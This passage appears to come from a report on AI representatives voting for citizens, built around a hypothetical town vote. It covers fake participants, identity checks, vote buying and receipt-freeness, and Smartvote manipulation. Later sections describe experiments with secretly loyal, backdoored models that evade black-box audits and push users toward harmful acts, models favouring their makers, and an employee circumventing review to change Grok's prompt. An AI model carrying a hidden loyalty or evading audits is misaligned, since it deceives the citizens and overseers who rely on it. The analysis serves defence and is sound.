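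Sampling could work better in the town if everyone replied. A random sample of 75 of the 1,041 participants would include at least one of the 41 fakes about 96% of the time. The council would have to write to participants' home addresses or visit them, because an attacker who controls a fake citizen's email account can confirm that the citizen exists.

### What AI changes, and what investigators have seen

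The fake FCC comments were detectable partly because hundreds of thousands of them were nearly identical, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York. A language model could avoid this repetition by wording every comment differently. The Brennan Center describes a 2020 experiment in which researchers sent about 35,000 emails to more than 7,000 US state legislators, half written by people and half by the early model GPT-3. Legislators answered both kinds equally often on three issues, and answered the AI emails less often on three others, by 2% on average.

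In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) forecast that single operators will run thousands of AI personas that remember past conversations, pick up each community's slang and are active at irregular hours. The personas would test messages on their audience and copy whatever worked. Detection software usually looks for accounts that behave too much alike, so it could miss these personas. Researchers have mostly shown these abilities separately, and the paper doesn't document a working swarm that combines them all.

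The operations investigators have caught still depend heavily on people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese campaign with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on its own computers. Its attack on the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi drew almost no attention, and the YouTube videos OpenAI found had fewer than ten views each.

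In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reported on accounts that posed as Americans worried about data centres and electricity prices. Most of their posts got little or no response. OpenAI has a commercial stake in that debate, and it mainly sees operations that use its own models. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), OpenAI said it had banned another group of accounts, from Russia, in August. In October, US officials feared that foreign governments would use AI to plan campaigns against the midterm elections, but it wasn't clear that they were doing so (Drozdiak, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, 2026).

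The low view counts are reassuring about social media, where a post needs an audience to have any effect. They are little reassurance about a platform for AI representatives, where forty-one accounts would pass the congestion charge even if nobody read them.

### Three ways to check that a participant is one real person

A government digital identity is the most direct check against fake participants. A state office examines the nurse's documents and gives her a card or phone app that holds a secret cryptographic key. When she registers her representative, the card or app uses the key to sign a message from the platform. The platform checks the signature against the state's records and accepts one representative per identity number.

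Estonia already uses such a system for voting, taxes, education and policing, as Jain, Vance-Law and colleagues (2023) describe in *AI and Democracy's Digital Identity Crisis*. It suits a town vote because the council can compare the numbers with its electoral roll. But the platform also receives the nurse's name, and could store it with everything she has told her representative about politics.

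A personhood credential is meant to prove that its holder is a real person, and only one, without revealing which person. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Personhood credentials*. A later paper with a similar title, *Personhood Credentials* (2025), describes three parties: the user, an issuer that checks people, and a service provider, which in the town would be the voting platform. One common design works like this:

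1. The issuer checks that the nurse is real and has not already received a credential. It might look at her documents, meet her or scan her iris.
2. It adds her credential to a list of valid ones. The matching secret number, s, stays on her phone.
3. When she registers for the vote, her phone computes a pseudonym, N = H(s, name of the vote). H is a hash function, which always gives the same output for the same input but is impractical to reverse.
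4. The phone sends N with a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that N comes from the secret behind some credential on the list.
5. The platform rejects N if somebody has already registered with it.

If the nurse tries to register twice, her phone produces the same N and the platform turns her away. It produces a different N for another service, so the two services can't match their records. For a local vote, the issuer would also have to certify that she lives in the town. The credential doesn't show that a human is typing, which suits this purpose because the nurse can use the credential to authorise her representative.

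Vouching needs no official issuer. Existing members confirm that they know a newcomer, and software treats the confirmations as a network of trust. Jain and colleagues warn that these networks are also open to Sybil attacks, because fake members can vouch for each other. If each member may admit two people, one dishonest resident can admit two fakes, who admit four more, and after five rounds there are 62 fakes. If only residents whom the council has met in person may vouch, the attacker needs 21 dishonest residents to get 41 fakes in. Vouching also favours people with many friends in the town over those who have just moved there.

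### Surveillance, exclusion and the case for several issuers

The main objection to strong identity checks is that they can damage the democracy they are supposed to protect. Jain and colleagues expect governments to respond to AI impersonation with central identity systems, and note that no technical safeguard prevents the Estonian government from misusing its own. Biometric systems can exclude vulnerable people, and people can't change their irises if their scans are stolen. Operators of Worldcoin, a project that scans irises and pays people in cryptocurrency, have stolen payments and tried to fake scans. Kenya suspended the project in 2023.

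The charge would also pass if an identity check kept out 41 opponents, or about 8% of them. This could happen by accident if older residents are more likely both to oppose the charge and to lack a suitable phone. A check that blocked 41 fake supporters but also kept out 41 real opponents would produce the same wrong result as having no check.

Jain and colleagues reply that society should combine many sources of identity, such as government offices, companies, community groups and personal contacts, so that no single one is essential. If one issuer rejects or spies on someone, that person can then go to another. Personhood credentials also help protect against surveillance, since the issuer doesn't see where people use them.

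Relying on several issuers works less well for voting than for ordinary websites, because one person can get several votes. If the town accepts a credential from any of five issuers, one person can register five times. Eleven existing supporters could each register four extra times, adding 44 votes, enough to pass the charge.

The town could instead require each participant to present credentials from three of the five issuers. Nobody can make two separate sets of three from five credentials, so each person gets at most one vote. In general, with n issuers and k credentials required, a person can register at most n/k times, rounded down. But a resident who can satisfy only two issuers would lose her vote, so the rule brings back some of the exclusion that the extra issuers were supposed to prevent. An in-person desk at the town hall would help these residents more than another app would.

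Issuers can cheat as well. In a town of 1,000, a corrupt issuer could create 41 extra credentials, and nobody could tell which votes were cast with them, because a zero-knowledge proof hides which credential a voter used. A public count of credentials would at least show that there were 1,041.

### Why vote buyers need proof

The town can get a false result even if all of these checks succeed, because a real, unique citizen can sell her vote or give in to a threat. Getting 21 opponents to switch their votes this way is enough to change the result.

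The usual protection is receipt-freeness, a term Josh Benaloh and Dwight Tuinstra introduced in 1994. A voting system is receipt-free if a voter can't prove to anyone how she voted, even if she wants to. This goes further than ordinary secrecy, which only lets her keep her vote private. Without proof, a buyer can't tell whether she voted as agreed.

Suppose a buyer offers $100 a vote and wants 21 votes. If sellers can prove how they voted, the votes cost $2,100. If nobody can check and only a third of sellers keep their promise, the buyer has to pay 63 people a total of $6,300 for the same 21 votes, and any of those people might go to the police.

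In 2005 Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson described a stronger property, coercion resistance, which also covers people who are forced to abstain or hand over their voting credentials. This matters in the town because an employer who can see who voted, but not how, could still order opponents to abstain.

An AI representative makes vote buying easier. Someone who sells her vote can still vote as she likes in a polling booth. But if the buyer watches her type his instruction into her representative, a faithful representative will carry it out unless she later changes it.

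### How a log becomes a receipt

The nurse needs some way to inspect what her representative did, and the obvious tool is a log of what it read, why it reached its position and how it voted. She could show the same log to a buyer. A screenshot proves little because she could edit it, but a live login is much harder to fake. If an operator also signed each entry so that nobody could alter it unnoticed, both the nurse and the buyer would have better evidence.

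Leaving the vote out of the log doesn't fully solve the problem, because anyone who has the nurse's profile, the operator's prompt and access to the same model can predict her representative's vote by running the model. The predictions won't always be right, but a buyer who has to pay for 21 votes can tolerate a few errors.

Published rankings can also let a vote buyer check how sellers voted, even without a log. Ten consensus statements can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways. A buyer could tell each seller to put the buyer's statement first and the other nine in an agreed, unusual order, then look for that order in the results. Election researchers call this the Italian attack. It depends on the platform publishing complete rankings, so publishing only the pairwise totals would make it much harder.

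Small groups reveal votes more directly. If all five members of a group support a proposal, the total shows how each of them voted.

### Vote buying in blockchain organisations

The closest worked example comes from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). These groups hold money and vote through software on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Members usually have votes in proportion to the digital tokens they own. In 2018 Philip Daian, Tyler Kell, Ian Miers and Ari Juels described a "dark DAO", a hidden organisation set up to buy votes in another one.

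This vote-buying scheme relies on trusted hardware, a sealed part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running and that even the computer's owner can't read. The seller puts her voting key under the control of a program in the sealed area. The program lets the buyer use the key for one ballot only, and pays the seller when it casts the vote. The buyer can't take her tokens, and she can't secretly vote differently. Outsiders can't see who has joined or how many votes the buyer controls. Juels and other colleagues built a working prototype in 2023.

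Votes are already traded more openly on the website LobbyFi, where token holders delegate their votes in return for payment and the site sells the use of those votes. In spring 2025, one buyer paid 5 ether, roughly $10,000, to direct about 19 million votes in a committee election at Arbitrum, a large blockchain project. The tokens behind those votes were worth several million dollars. Similarly, a company could offer townspeople a free AI representative, or pay them $50 to use one, and then sell its influence over their votes.

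Votes in a DAO, unlike votes in a town, come with property that people are free to sell. Many DAO members also see little wrong with payment for votes, whereas buying votes in a public election is a crime almost everywhere. The dark DAO is therefore good evidence that vote buyers and sellers can enforce a deal without trusting each other, but weak evidence of how often citizens would accept one.

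The technique could carry over to AI representatives because developers want similar tools for honest reasons. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, treat verifiable computation, which lets an agent prove that it ran correctly, as the foundation of trust between AI agents and blockchains. If the nurse's representative can prove to her which instructions it followed, it may be able to prove the same to a buyer. A seller could also rent out a personhood credential through sealed hardware, and the uniqueness check would still succeed.

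### Designs that reduce the conflict

One approach is to let people change their votes in private. Estonians who vote online can vote again, and only the last vote counts. A paper vote overrides an online one. For a short time after voting online, voters can use a phone app to check that the server stored the right choice. A buyer who watches this check can see how the person voted, but can't be sure the vote will stand because the voter can still change it.

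For this to work with a representative, the log must not show the buyer that the nurse changed her mind. The platform could hide the final vote and let her override it at the town hall after online voting closes. She would then have to trust the platform to count the right vote, or have some other way to check that it did.

A second approach, from Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, is to give voters fake credentials. The nurse could hand an employer a password that opens a convincing decoy log, and the platform would silently ignore any vote cast with it. Ordinary users might find this confusing, and someone who used the decoy by mistake would lose her vote without knowing it. The Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure, which Vitalik Buterin proposed for blockchain votes in 2019, similarly lets voters secretly replace their keys, so a buyer never knows whether the key he paid for still works.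 However, the coordinator who counts the votes can see them and could tell a buyer.

Neither approach defeats a dark DAO that has held the key from the start, because the seller can't use the key to change anything. In 2023 Juels, Buterin and others proposed that voters prove they have full knowledge of their own keys, which they couldn't do if sealed hardware controlled the keys. In a small town, in-person registration with a new key would serve the same purpose, as long as the nurse didn't give the new key away.

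The council could also check separately whether the representative understood the nurse and whether the platform recorded her vote correctly, which a log mixes together. Benaloh devised a test for the second that leaves no receipt. The nurse's device encrypts her vote and commits to the result before she decides whether to cast or challenge it. If she challenges it, the device reveals how it encrypted the vote, she checks the encryption, and the platform discards that ballot. She then makes a new one.

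The device has to commit to each encrypted ballot before the voter reveals whether she will challenge it. If faulty software altered 21 votes and voters challenged one ballot in ten at random, they would have about an 89% chance of catching at least one altered vote. The nurse can later confirm that her encrypted ballot is in the count, but she can't use it to show anyone how she voted.

Without a readable record, it is harder to check whether the representative understood the nurse. The conflict between checking the representative and keeping the vote secret shrinks most if the representative shows its sources and recommends a vote, and the nurse casts her own vote in secret. A buyer who reads the record then learns only what the representative recommended. However, the nurse has to spend a few minutes on every ballot, and a relative standing behind her at home can still see how she votes.

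## Control by developers, operators and those who write the questions

Someone who buys votes on the congestion charge has to find and pay 21 of its opponents. The operator of the town's platform can alter all 1,000 representatives by editing one sentence in their shared instructions, and the developer of the base model can alter them with an update. The people who write the interview questions have similar power, because their questions largely determine what goes into each citizen's profile.

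### Whether developers and operators are outside parties

There is a reasonable case that developers, operators and question writers are not outside parties. The nurse chose the service, and it can't work unless somebody trains a model, words a prompt and picks a counting rule. None of these choices is neutral, but if every choice that affects a vote counted as outside interference, no representative would be free of it, and an auditor would learn nothing from the label.

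The opposing argument is that developers and operators have interests of their own. The council may want the revenue from the charge, and an AI company may want lighter regulation. The nurse accepted the terms of service to get a representative, not to let a company decide how she votes. The operator also runs the platform's defences, which a lobby group would have to get past.

By the definition used here, whether an operator's choice counts as manipulation depends on what the principals have authorised. Terms that let an operator "improve the service" are too vague to authorise a political choice. A better test is whether the operator told people about the specific choice and let them refuse it without losing their vote. A secret instruction favouring "modern" transport policy would fail this test. The deliberation website Habermolt publishes its rule against vague statements, so users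 can at least find the rule and object to it.

An accidental leaning in the base model is harder to classify, since nobody intended to exceed an authorisation. It seems fair to treat it as an ordinary error until the developer or operator learns of it and fails to disclose it.

### How Smartvote matches voters with candidates

The best measurements of this kind of power come from a simpler technology, the voting advice application, which asks voters and candidates the same questions and recommends the candidates whose answers are closest to the voter's. Up to 20% of eligible Swiss voters used Smartvote, the country's main voting advice application, before the 2023 national election. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) used the answers of 485,838 voters and 4,983 candidates to simulate three kinds of adversary: candidates and their parties, the platform's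 operator, and the people who design the questions.

The full questionnaire has 75 questions. On most of them, "no" counts as 0, "rather no" as 25, "rather yes" as 75 and "yes" as 100. Smartvote then calculates the distance between a voter and a candidate:

d = √( Σ [wₜ(vₜ − cₜ)]² )

Here vₜ is the voter's answer to question t, cₜ is the candidate's, and wₜ is the importance the voter gives the question, normally 1. Smartvote converts the distance into a similarity score, where d_max is the largest distance possible:

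s = 100 × (1 − d / d_max)

Suppose there are only two questions. The nurse answers "yes" to more buses (100) and "no" to a congestion charge (0). Candidate Adams answers "yes" to both, and candidate Brown answers "rather yes" (75) to both. Adams differs from the nurse by 0 and 100, so the distance is √(0² + 100²) = 100. Brown differs by 25 and 75, so the distance is √(25² + 75²) ≈ 79. The largest possible distance is √(100² + 100²) ≈ 141, so Adams's similarity to the nurse is 29% and Brown's is 44%.

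Both candidates are on the same side of both questions, and Brown wins only by answering less firmly. Squaring the differences makes one large disagreement count for more than several small ones. Other applications use other formulas, and the result changes with the formula.

| Formula | Adams | Brown | Recommended to the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartvote's distance | 100 | 79 | Brown |
| Sum of the differences (Germany's Wahl-O-Mat) | 100 | 100 | Tie |
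| Number of identical answers (the Dutch StemWijzer) | 1 | 0 | Adams |

The choice of questions can also change the scores. If the designers drop the question about the charge, Smartvote's own formula gives Adams 100% and Brown 75%.

### Eleven ways to change the recommendations

Berdoz and colleagues measured visibility, or how often a candidate or party appears among the top recommendations. For candidates, they counted as many top places as the canton has seats. A gain of 100% means visibility doubles. The table gives the largest gain they found for each weakness, along with their subjective ratings of how likely someone is to exploit it and how harmful that would be.

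| Who | What they could do | Largest gain | Likelihood / impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Use a computer search to find the answers that match the most voters | 259% | Low / high |
| Candidate | Moderate every answer, for example from "yes" to "rather yes" | 248% | High / high |
| Party | Put up more candidates | 345% | Medium / high |
| Party | Fill a list with candidates who answer alike | Not measured | Low / low |
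| Operator | Change the matching formula | 105% | Medium / medium |
| Operator | Choose how to break ties | 210% | Medium / medium |
| Operator | Change the numbers behind "more important" and "less important" | About 15% | Low / low |
| Operator | Put a party's best questions first, since people skip later ones | 6% | Low / low |
| Operator | Change how the similarity score is calculated for display | Not measured | Medium / low |
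| Question designer | Pick questions that suit one party | 261% | Low / high |
| Question designer | Ask a favourable question in several forms | Not measured | Medium / medium |

The computer search produced an imaginary candidate for Zurich who ranked in the top 36 for 53% of voters, compared with 25% for the most visible real candidate. With data from only 1% of the voters, the search could still produce a candidate who reached 52%. In St. Gallen, the Greens could raise their visibility by 120% if the questionnaire contained only the 12 questions that suited them best. Even without manipulation, Smartvote helped candidates near the start of the alphabet because it broke ties by surname.

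These are simulated best cases, and Berdoz and colleagues don't report that anyone has used the tricks. Even with a gain of 261%, a party with 1% of the recommendations would rise to only 3.6%. The gain from moderate answers assumes that only one party moderates, and it would presumably shrink if the others did the same. More visibility also doesn't necessarily bring more votes, although 67% of Smartvote users in an earlier survey said that Smartvote had influenced them.

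If Smartvote added up the differences between a voter's and a candidate's answers without squaring them, the average gain from moderate answers would fall from 207% to 46%, and the recommendations would match voters with their preferred party slightly more often (41.8% of the time instead of 41.0%). Politools, the non-profit behind Smartvote, is reviewing this change. Berdoz and colleagues also suggest random question order, random tie-breaking and a limit on how many candidates from one party a voter sees, but they haven't tested these measures extensively.

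### What carries over to AI representatives

Choosing the questions gives almost the same power with an AI representative. If the nurse is asked whether she wants cleaner air near schools, but never whether she can afford $40 a month, her profile will be filled with reasons to vote yes. Asking about air in three different ways could make it look like her main concern. A language model might detect the repetition or mistake it for emphasis, and the Smartvote study doesn't show which.

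Smartvote's formula is public and gives the same result every time, so outsiders could recompute the recommendations and find the flaws. A language model has no such formula. An operator could change one adjective in the prompt, and the only way to learn the effect would be to run the representatives again. In this respect an AI representative is harder to check than a voting advice application, although it can ask follow-up questions and consider things no questionnaire covers.

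The percentages in the table are not estimates for AI representatives. The candidates' tricks matter only when a representative chooses between candidates or proposals, because a yes/no vote has no competing positions to moderate. Smartvote users also fill in their own ballots, so they can ignore advice that looks wrong.

### Uneven treatment of the two sides

A model can favour one side without stating an opinion. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this covert political bias. It includes adding caveats to only one side's arguments or demanding more evidence from that side. Each answer may look defensible, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many of them.

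The researchers gave models matching requests on 50 pairs of opposed subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. A judge model then scored each model on sentiment consistency, which is how evenly it frames the two subjects, and helpfulness consistency, which is how directly it does what the user asked. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% for sentiment consistency and 76.3% for helpfulness consistency, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5% and 72.8%.

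The second score's name is misleading because it averages the helpfulness of individual answers, so a model equally unhelpful to both sides would score badly. The first score measures the size of the difference in framing but not which side benefits. Some difference in framing may also be accurate, because paired politicians or policies don't have identical records.

Phan and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, to be more consistent. For requests that test framing, the reward was in essence

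R = B × U

where B is highest when an answer falls midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning reference text, and U measures usefulness. Multiplying the two means that an evasive answer earns little, however balanced it is, and a broken one earns nothing. After training on about 1,000 prompts, the model's scores rose from 20.9% to 61.5% for sentiment and from 51.6% to 95.1% for helpfulness, higher than any commercial model in the comparison. On a separate test of even-handedness, it went from 82% to 98%. Simply telling a model to be even-handed worked less well. Anthropic's published instructions for this made Claude models more balanced but about equally less helpful.

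A weakness of the training is that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the reference texts. If its portrayal of the left or the right is skewed, the midpoint is skewed too. The topics were also American, and each test was a single exchange.

A representative is supposed to take its principal's side, so balance is the wrong goal for it. The useful part of the method is the paired comparison. An auditor could invent two citizens who feel equally strongly about the charge, one for it and one against, and check whether their representatives argue equally well.

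A vote may also concern the developer itself, for instance if it wants to build a data centre in the town. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable to their own makers than to the other companies. The study found no evidence of this bias in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. On a scale where 1 would mean that a model always defends its maker and condemns the rest, xAI's models scored 0.15. Detecting the bias took a large statistical test, and the study can't show whether the companies intended it.

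### Secret loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) covers the deliberate case. It defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without the knowledge of its operators, auditors or users. The actor could be a government, a company or a single executive. Public criticism and competition can work against a loyalty that a company admits to, but whoever plants a secret loyalty designs it to avoid both.

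*A research agenda for secret loyalties*, the researchers' summary of that paper, sorts these loyalties by how often they become active and how freely the model then acts. A representative with a narrow loyalty might vote yes whenever a ballot contains a certain phrase, while one with a broad loyalty might look for ways to help the mayor in every deliberation. Researchers have produced narrow loyalties in experiments but do not yet know whether current methods can produce broad ones.

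Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built three models with a secret loyalty to one politician from versions of Qwen 2.5. They trained them to encourage users with extreme views towards harmful acts that would benefit the politician, and to behave normally otherwise. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations that met the conditions and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not. Auditors who didn't know which politician to look for failed to detect the loyalty with any of five questioning techniques. When they knew, the best technique detected it in 17% of attempts.

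Inspecting the training data was more effective. Another model could pick out the planted examples even after the researchers diluted them, though less precisely. This would be of limited use to a town, since a developer who planted a loyalty would also control access to the data. The models were small and the behaviour was extreme, so the experiment provides little evidence about a slight preference in a council vote, which might be even harder to spot. Unlike a general auditor, a town can list the people who stand to gain. It could show representatives the same proposal under the mayor's name and under a rival's, and compare the votes.

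### The change to Grok's instructions

An operator's employee can steer a model by changing its prompt, without retraining it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that on 14 May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began telling users of X about "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's explanation that someone had changed the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and xAI called it unauthorised and a violation of its policies.

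According to Newsday (2025), an employee made the change. xAI had a review process for such edits, but the company said the process "was circumvented" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches*, 2025). xAI promised extra checks and began to publish Grok's prompts, but it didn't say what happened to those responsible. This account comes from xAI itself, whose controls failed.

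The public noticed this edit because Grok gave the planted answer even to people who hadn't asked about South Africa. If the edit had affected only questions about South Africa, it might have lasted much longer. In the town, a careful insider would limit the edit to questions about the charge.

Two months later, users found that Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI said this was unintended and happened because the model could identify xAI as its developer. Users still got answers shaped by the opinions of xAI's owner, but if xAI's explanation is right, this wasn't a secret loyalty as Kwon and colleagues define it, because their definition requires intent.

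### Who controls Diella

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella, Albania's virtual minister, and wrote the scripts that guide its answers. Microsoft supplies the underlying language models, which come from OpenAI. Tirana Times notes that AKSHI is an office under the prime minister's authority. The prime minister, Edi Rama, is also legally responsible for Diella. Political control of the system therefore rests with Rama alone, through AKSHI.

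In December 2025, three months after Diella's appointment, anti-corruption prosecutors put the director and deputy director of AKSHI, the agency behind Diella, at the centre of a case about a "structured criminal group", according to Tirana Times' *A Structured Criminal Group Inside a National Security Institution* (2025). IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, and that more than €40 million in assets is subject to seizure orders. Prosecutors also allege that suspects used threats and violence to make rival bidders withdraw complaints, Tirana Times reports. These are accusations, and neither article describes tampering with Diella.

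The case still matters because of the work planned for Diella. Alfapress's summary of *New York Times* reporting describes a plan for Diella to summarise bids and assess which bidder is best qualified. AKSHI, the agency under investigation for rigging tenders, would then maintain the software that compares bids. The same article notes that Diella's work can be audited, but an audit would protect bidders only if the auditors didn't depend on AKSHI for access.

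The timetable for using AI in procurement is unclear. In October 2026, Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) reported that the economy minister had promised it within the autumn, but *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, from the government's Media and Information Agency, gives the target as autumn of the following year. For now, Diella acts partly as a spokesperson. 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci* reports that Diella presented a reform of centralised purchasing in a video message.

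### Safeguards against the people in charge

Publishing the system prompt, as xAI now does, lets outsiders look for a slant, but it also helps attackers write hidden instructions to suit the prompt. A published prompt also isn't necessarily the one in use. The operator could publish a hash of the prompt before voting starts and run the system on trusted hardware, which can prove that the prompt in use matches the hash. The log should also record the model version, because a new model can change votes even if the prompt stays the same. And since someone at xAI got around the review process, the software itself should block any edit that two people haven't signed.

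Independent auditors can test what publication misses, but they need to use ordinary accounts, because an operator that recognised test accounts could treat them better than other accounts. The evidence on secret loyalties suggests that auditors also need access to training data, which few developers give. Kwon and colleagues advise governments to get their evaluation tools from a different source than the systems being evaluated. They also advise developers to restrict access to training, even for executives.

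Competition between providers makes cheating harder to hide. If the town divided its citizens evenly among four operators, each would serve about 130 opponents of the charge. A dishonest operator would then have to switch the votes of 16% of its opponents to get 21 votes, instead of 4% of all 520. This benefit disappears if all four use the same base model and its developer is the one cheating.

Citizens could also run representatives on their own devices, where no operator can rewrite the instructions or read the profile. The developer's training would still shape how these representatives behave. The small models that fit on such devices are more vulnerable to planted instructions, and most people wouldn't want to maintain their own representative.

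The organization that writes the questions should not also run the platform. Politools does both for Smartvote, though it gathers proposals from the public and has outside experts check the draft. Separation stops one body from holding both powers, but a biased question-writer can still do a lot of damage alone. In the town, each campaign could write its own interview. If a citizen's representative voted differently after one interview than after the other, the platform would ask her directly.

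A legal duty of loyalty would address the operator's motives. Lawyers and trustees have to put the interests of the people they serve before their own. An operator, however, serves citizens who want opposite things, so it can't advance everyone's interests at once. Its duty would have to be to follow each person's instructions and treat them all equally. Training can support such a duty. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that models trained to protect their principals leaked less information and did their tasks better, and describes loyalty as "constrained helpfulness, not refusal". But this training protects the principal from the other side in a negotiation, and an operator that wanted to cheat could leave it out.

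### What European law covers

Under the EU's AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. Its providers must manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and protect the system against tampering, including data poisoning. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so operators need to check which date is in force.

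The category may not include AI political representatives. A provider could argue that its system is intended to carry out voters' wishes, not to influence them. The Act also exempts systems whose output people don't directly see, such as software for organising a campaign. A representative that advises the nurse is therefore more clearly covered than one that votes without showing her anything, although the second has more power. A council consultation is neither an election nor a referendum, so the category probably doesn't cover it.

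The Act has also banned certain manipulative techniques since February 2025, but only those that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. If an operator alters the nurse's representative and she never finds out, her own behaviour hasn't changed. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which Finke and Casper cite, forbids the largest platforms from ranking their own products above similar ones from competitors. That rule would not obviously apply to a representative that argued for its developer's data centre.

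## Checks by the represented person, and whether AI votes should bind

If every other defence fails and the nurse's representative is about to vote the wrong way, she may still notice and stop the vote, because nobody knows better than she does what she wants. But her check works only if she looks, recognises the mistake and can still change the result.

### What Habermolt's users corrected

Users of the deliberation website Habermolt can correct their agents at any time, but Low and colleagues found that only 8 of the 91 users whose hosted agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one. Some of the other 83 may have been satisfied, but nobody asked them, so the low number of users who made revisions doesn't show that the agents were accurate.

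In a sample of 12 exchanges, users told their agents what was wrong. Some agents had overstated a view, for example by calling AI "essential" infrastructure when the user would say "supporting". Others had left out a position the user also held, and one had written prose its user couldn't understand. Nine exchanges ended with a saved correction. In the other three the user gave up, in one case because the agent conceded a historical point but kept the conclusion the user objected to.

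A correction usually changed the user's profile, and so the agent's later opinions, but not the opinions the agent had already submitted elsewhere. Users had to correct those themselves, which takes more work the more an agent does for them. If the nurse's profile wrongly recorded that she hates traffic, and her agent had relied on this error in 30 deliberations, she would have to find and fix all 30 herself.

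The platform also can't tell whether a user is correcting a mistake or has changed her mind. A mistake should be fixed everywhere, but a new opinion may apply only from then on. Low and colleagues suggest asking users which it is, and storing the profile as separate items, each linked to the opinions it influenced. In the town, a correction would also have to arrive before the count closes.

### Whether people notice an altered answer

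Research on voting machines distinguishes voters who don't check their ballots from those who check but miss an error. In *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020) had 108 people vote on a touchscreen in a mock election, then gave them printed ballots with some choices changed. Only 25 people examined the printout, but 19 of them (17.6% of all participants) noticed a change. Reminders raised the share who examined it from 2% to 44%.

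In a later experiment, described in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (2022), Kortum, Byrne and colleagues required people to compare their ballots with the list of candidates they had used to vote. Participants made 4 errors in 1,440 contests. Few people check without being told to, even in real elections. In Estonia's 2024 European Parliament election, a record high of nearly 10% of online voters used the app that verifies their vote (RIA, *I-voting*, 2025).

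If a share d of the affected citizens notice and correct their switched votes, an attacker who needs 21 switches to pass the congestion charge must make 21 / (1 − d). When d is 17.6%, the attacker must switch 26 votes instead of 21, so the checks make the attack only slightly harder. They are more useful for detecting it, because the chance that at least one of the 26 citizens notices is over 99%.

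Ordinary errors can hide this alarm. If representatives get 15% of citizens wrong without any attack, and 17.6% of those citizens complain, the council receives about 26 complaints. The attack adds four or five more, about as much as the number would vary by chance. *On the security of ballot marking devices* (2019) makes the same point about voters who ask for a new ballot. Some always do, so only a rate reliably above normal is a useful signal.

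The people in the ballot experiments also had a list to check against, whereas the nurse has to compare her representative's vote with her own opinion, which is less fixed. For *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues secretly altered people's answers to a political survey during a Swedish election campaign, then asked them to explain the altered answers. Participants detected no more than 22% of the changes. *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback about people's survey answers made them see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least briefly.

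The effect isn't the same everywhere. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no change in voting intentions in Argentina. Participants were also less confident about altered answers than about real ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration.

A review message that begins "You support the charge because you care about clean air" could therefore lead the nurse to accept a vote she never wanted. It would be safer to ask for her view before showing her the representative's vote. Asking how sure she is could also help, since the Argentine result suggests that low confidence might reveal some errors she would otherwise miss.

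### When a representative should ask first

A representative could reduce the need for corrections by asking before it votes. In AI Frontiers, Schneier and Sanders suggest that the representative should guess its owner's answer, check the guess with her, and learn from its mistakes how often to consult her. People differ in how many errors they will tolerate, so each owner could set her own limit.

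In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) show how this could work for people who own shares through a fund. Their proposed representative estimates the probability that its principal would support a proposal. The operator could set a threshold, such as 90%, and require the representative to ask the principal when the estimate is lower.

Suppose 700 of the town's representatives are 97% sure on average and the other 300 are 70% sure. If these figures are accurate, the representatives would make about 111 mistakes by voting without asking the people they represent, 21 in the first group and 90 in the second. If the 300 ask and everyone answers, only the first group's 21 mistakes remain.

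The threshold gives little protection against an attack, because a hidden instruction can make a representative confident in the wrong vote. It would be better to have a second model, from another developer, predict each citizen's vote from her interview alone. The nurse would then get a question whenever the two models disagreed. No comment or web page could mislead the second model, and because it comes from another developer, it could also help to catch a poisoned base model.

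If each model is wrong 15% of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree on about 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 25.5% of citizens and are both wrong on about 0.15² = 2.25%. A town of 1,000 would have to question 255 people, and about 22 errors would still get through, split between the two sides. More would get through if the models tended to make the same errors. Using a second model would also lead to a question when the first had found a good new argument, which is reasonable if the nurse wants the last word.

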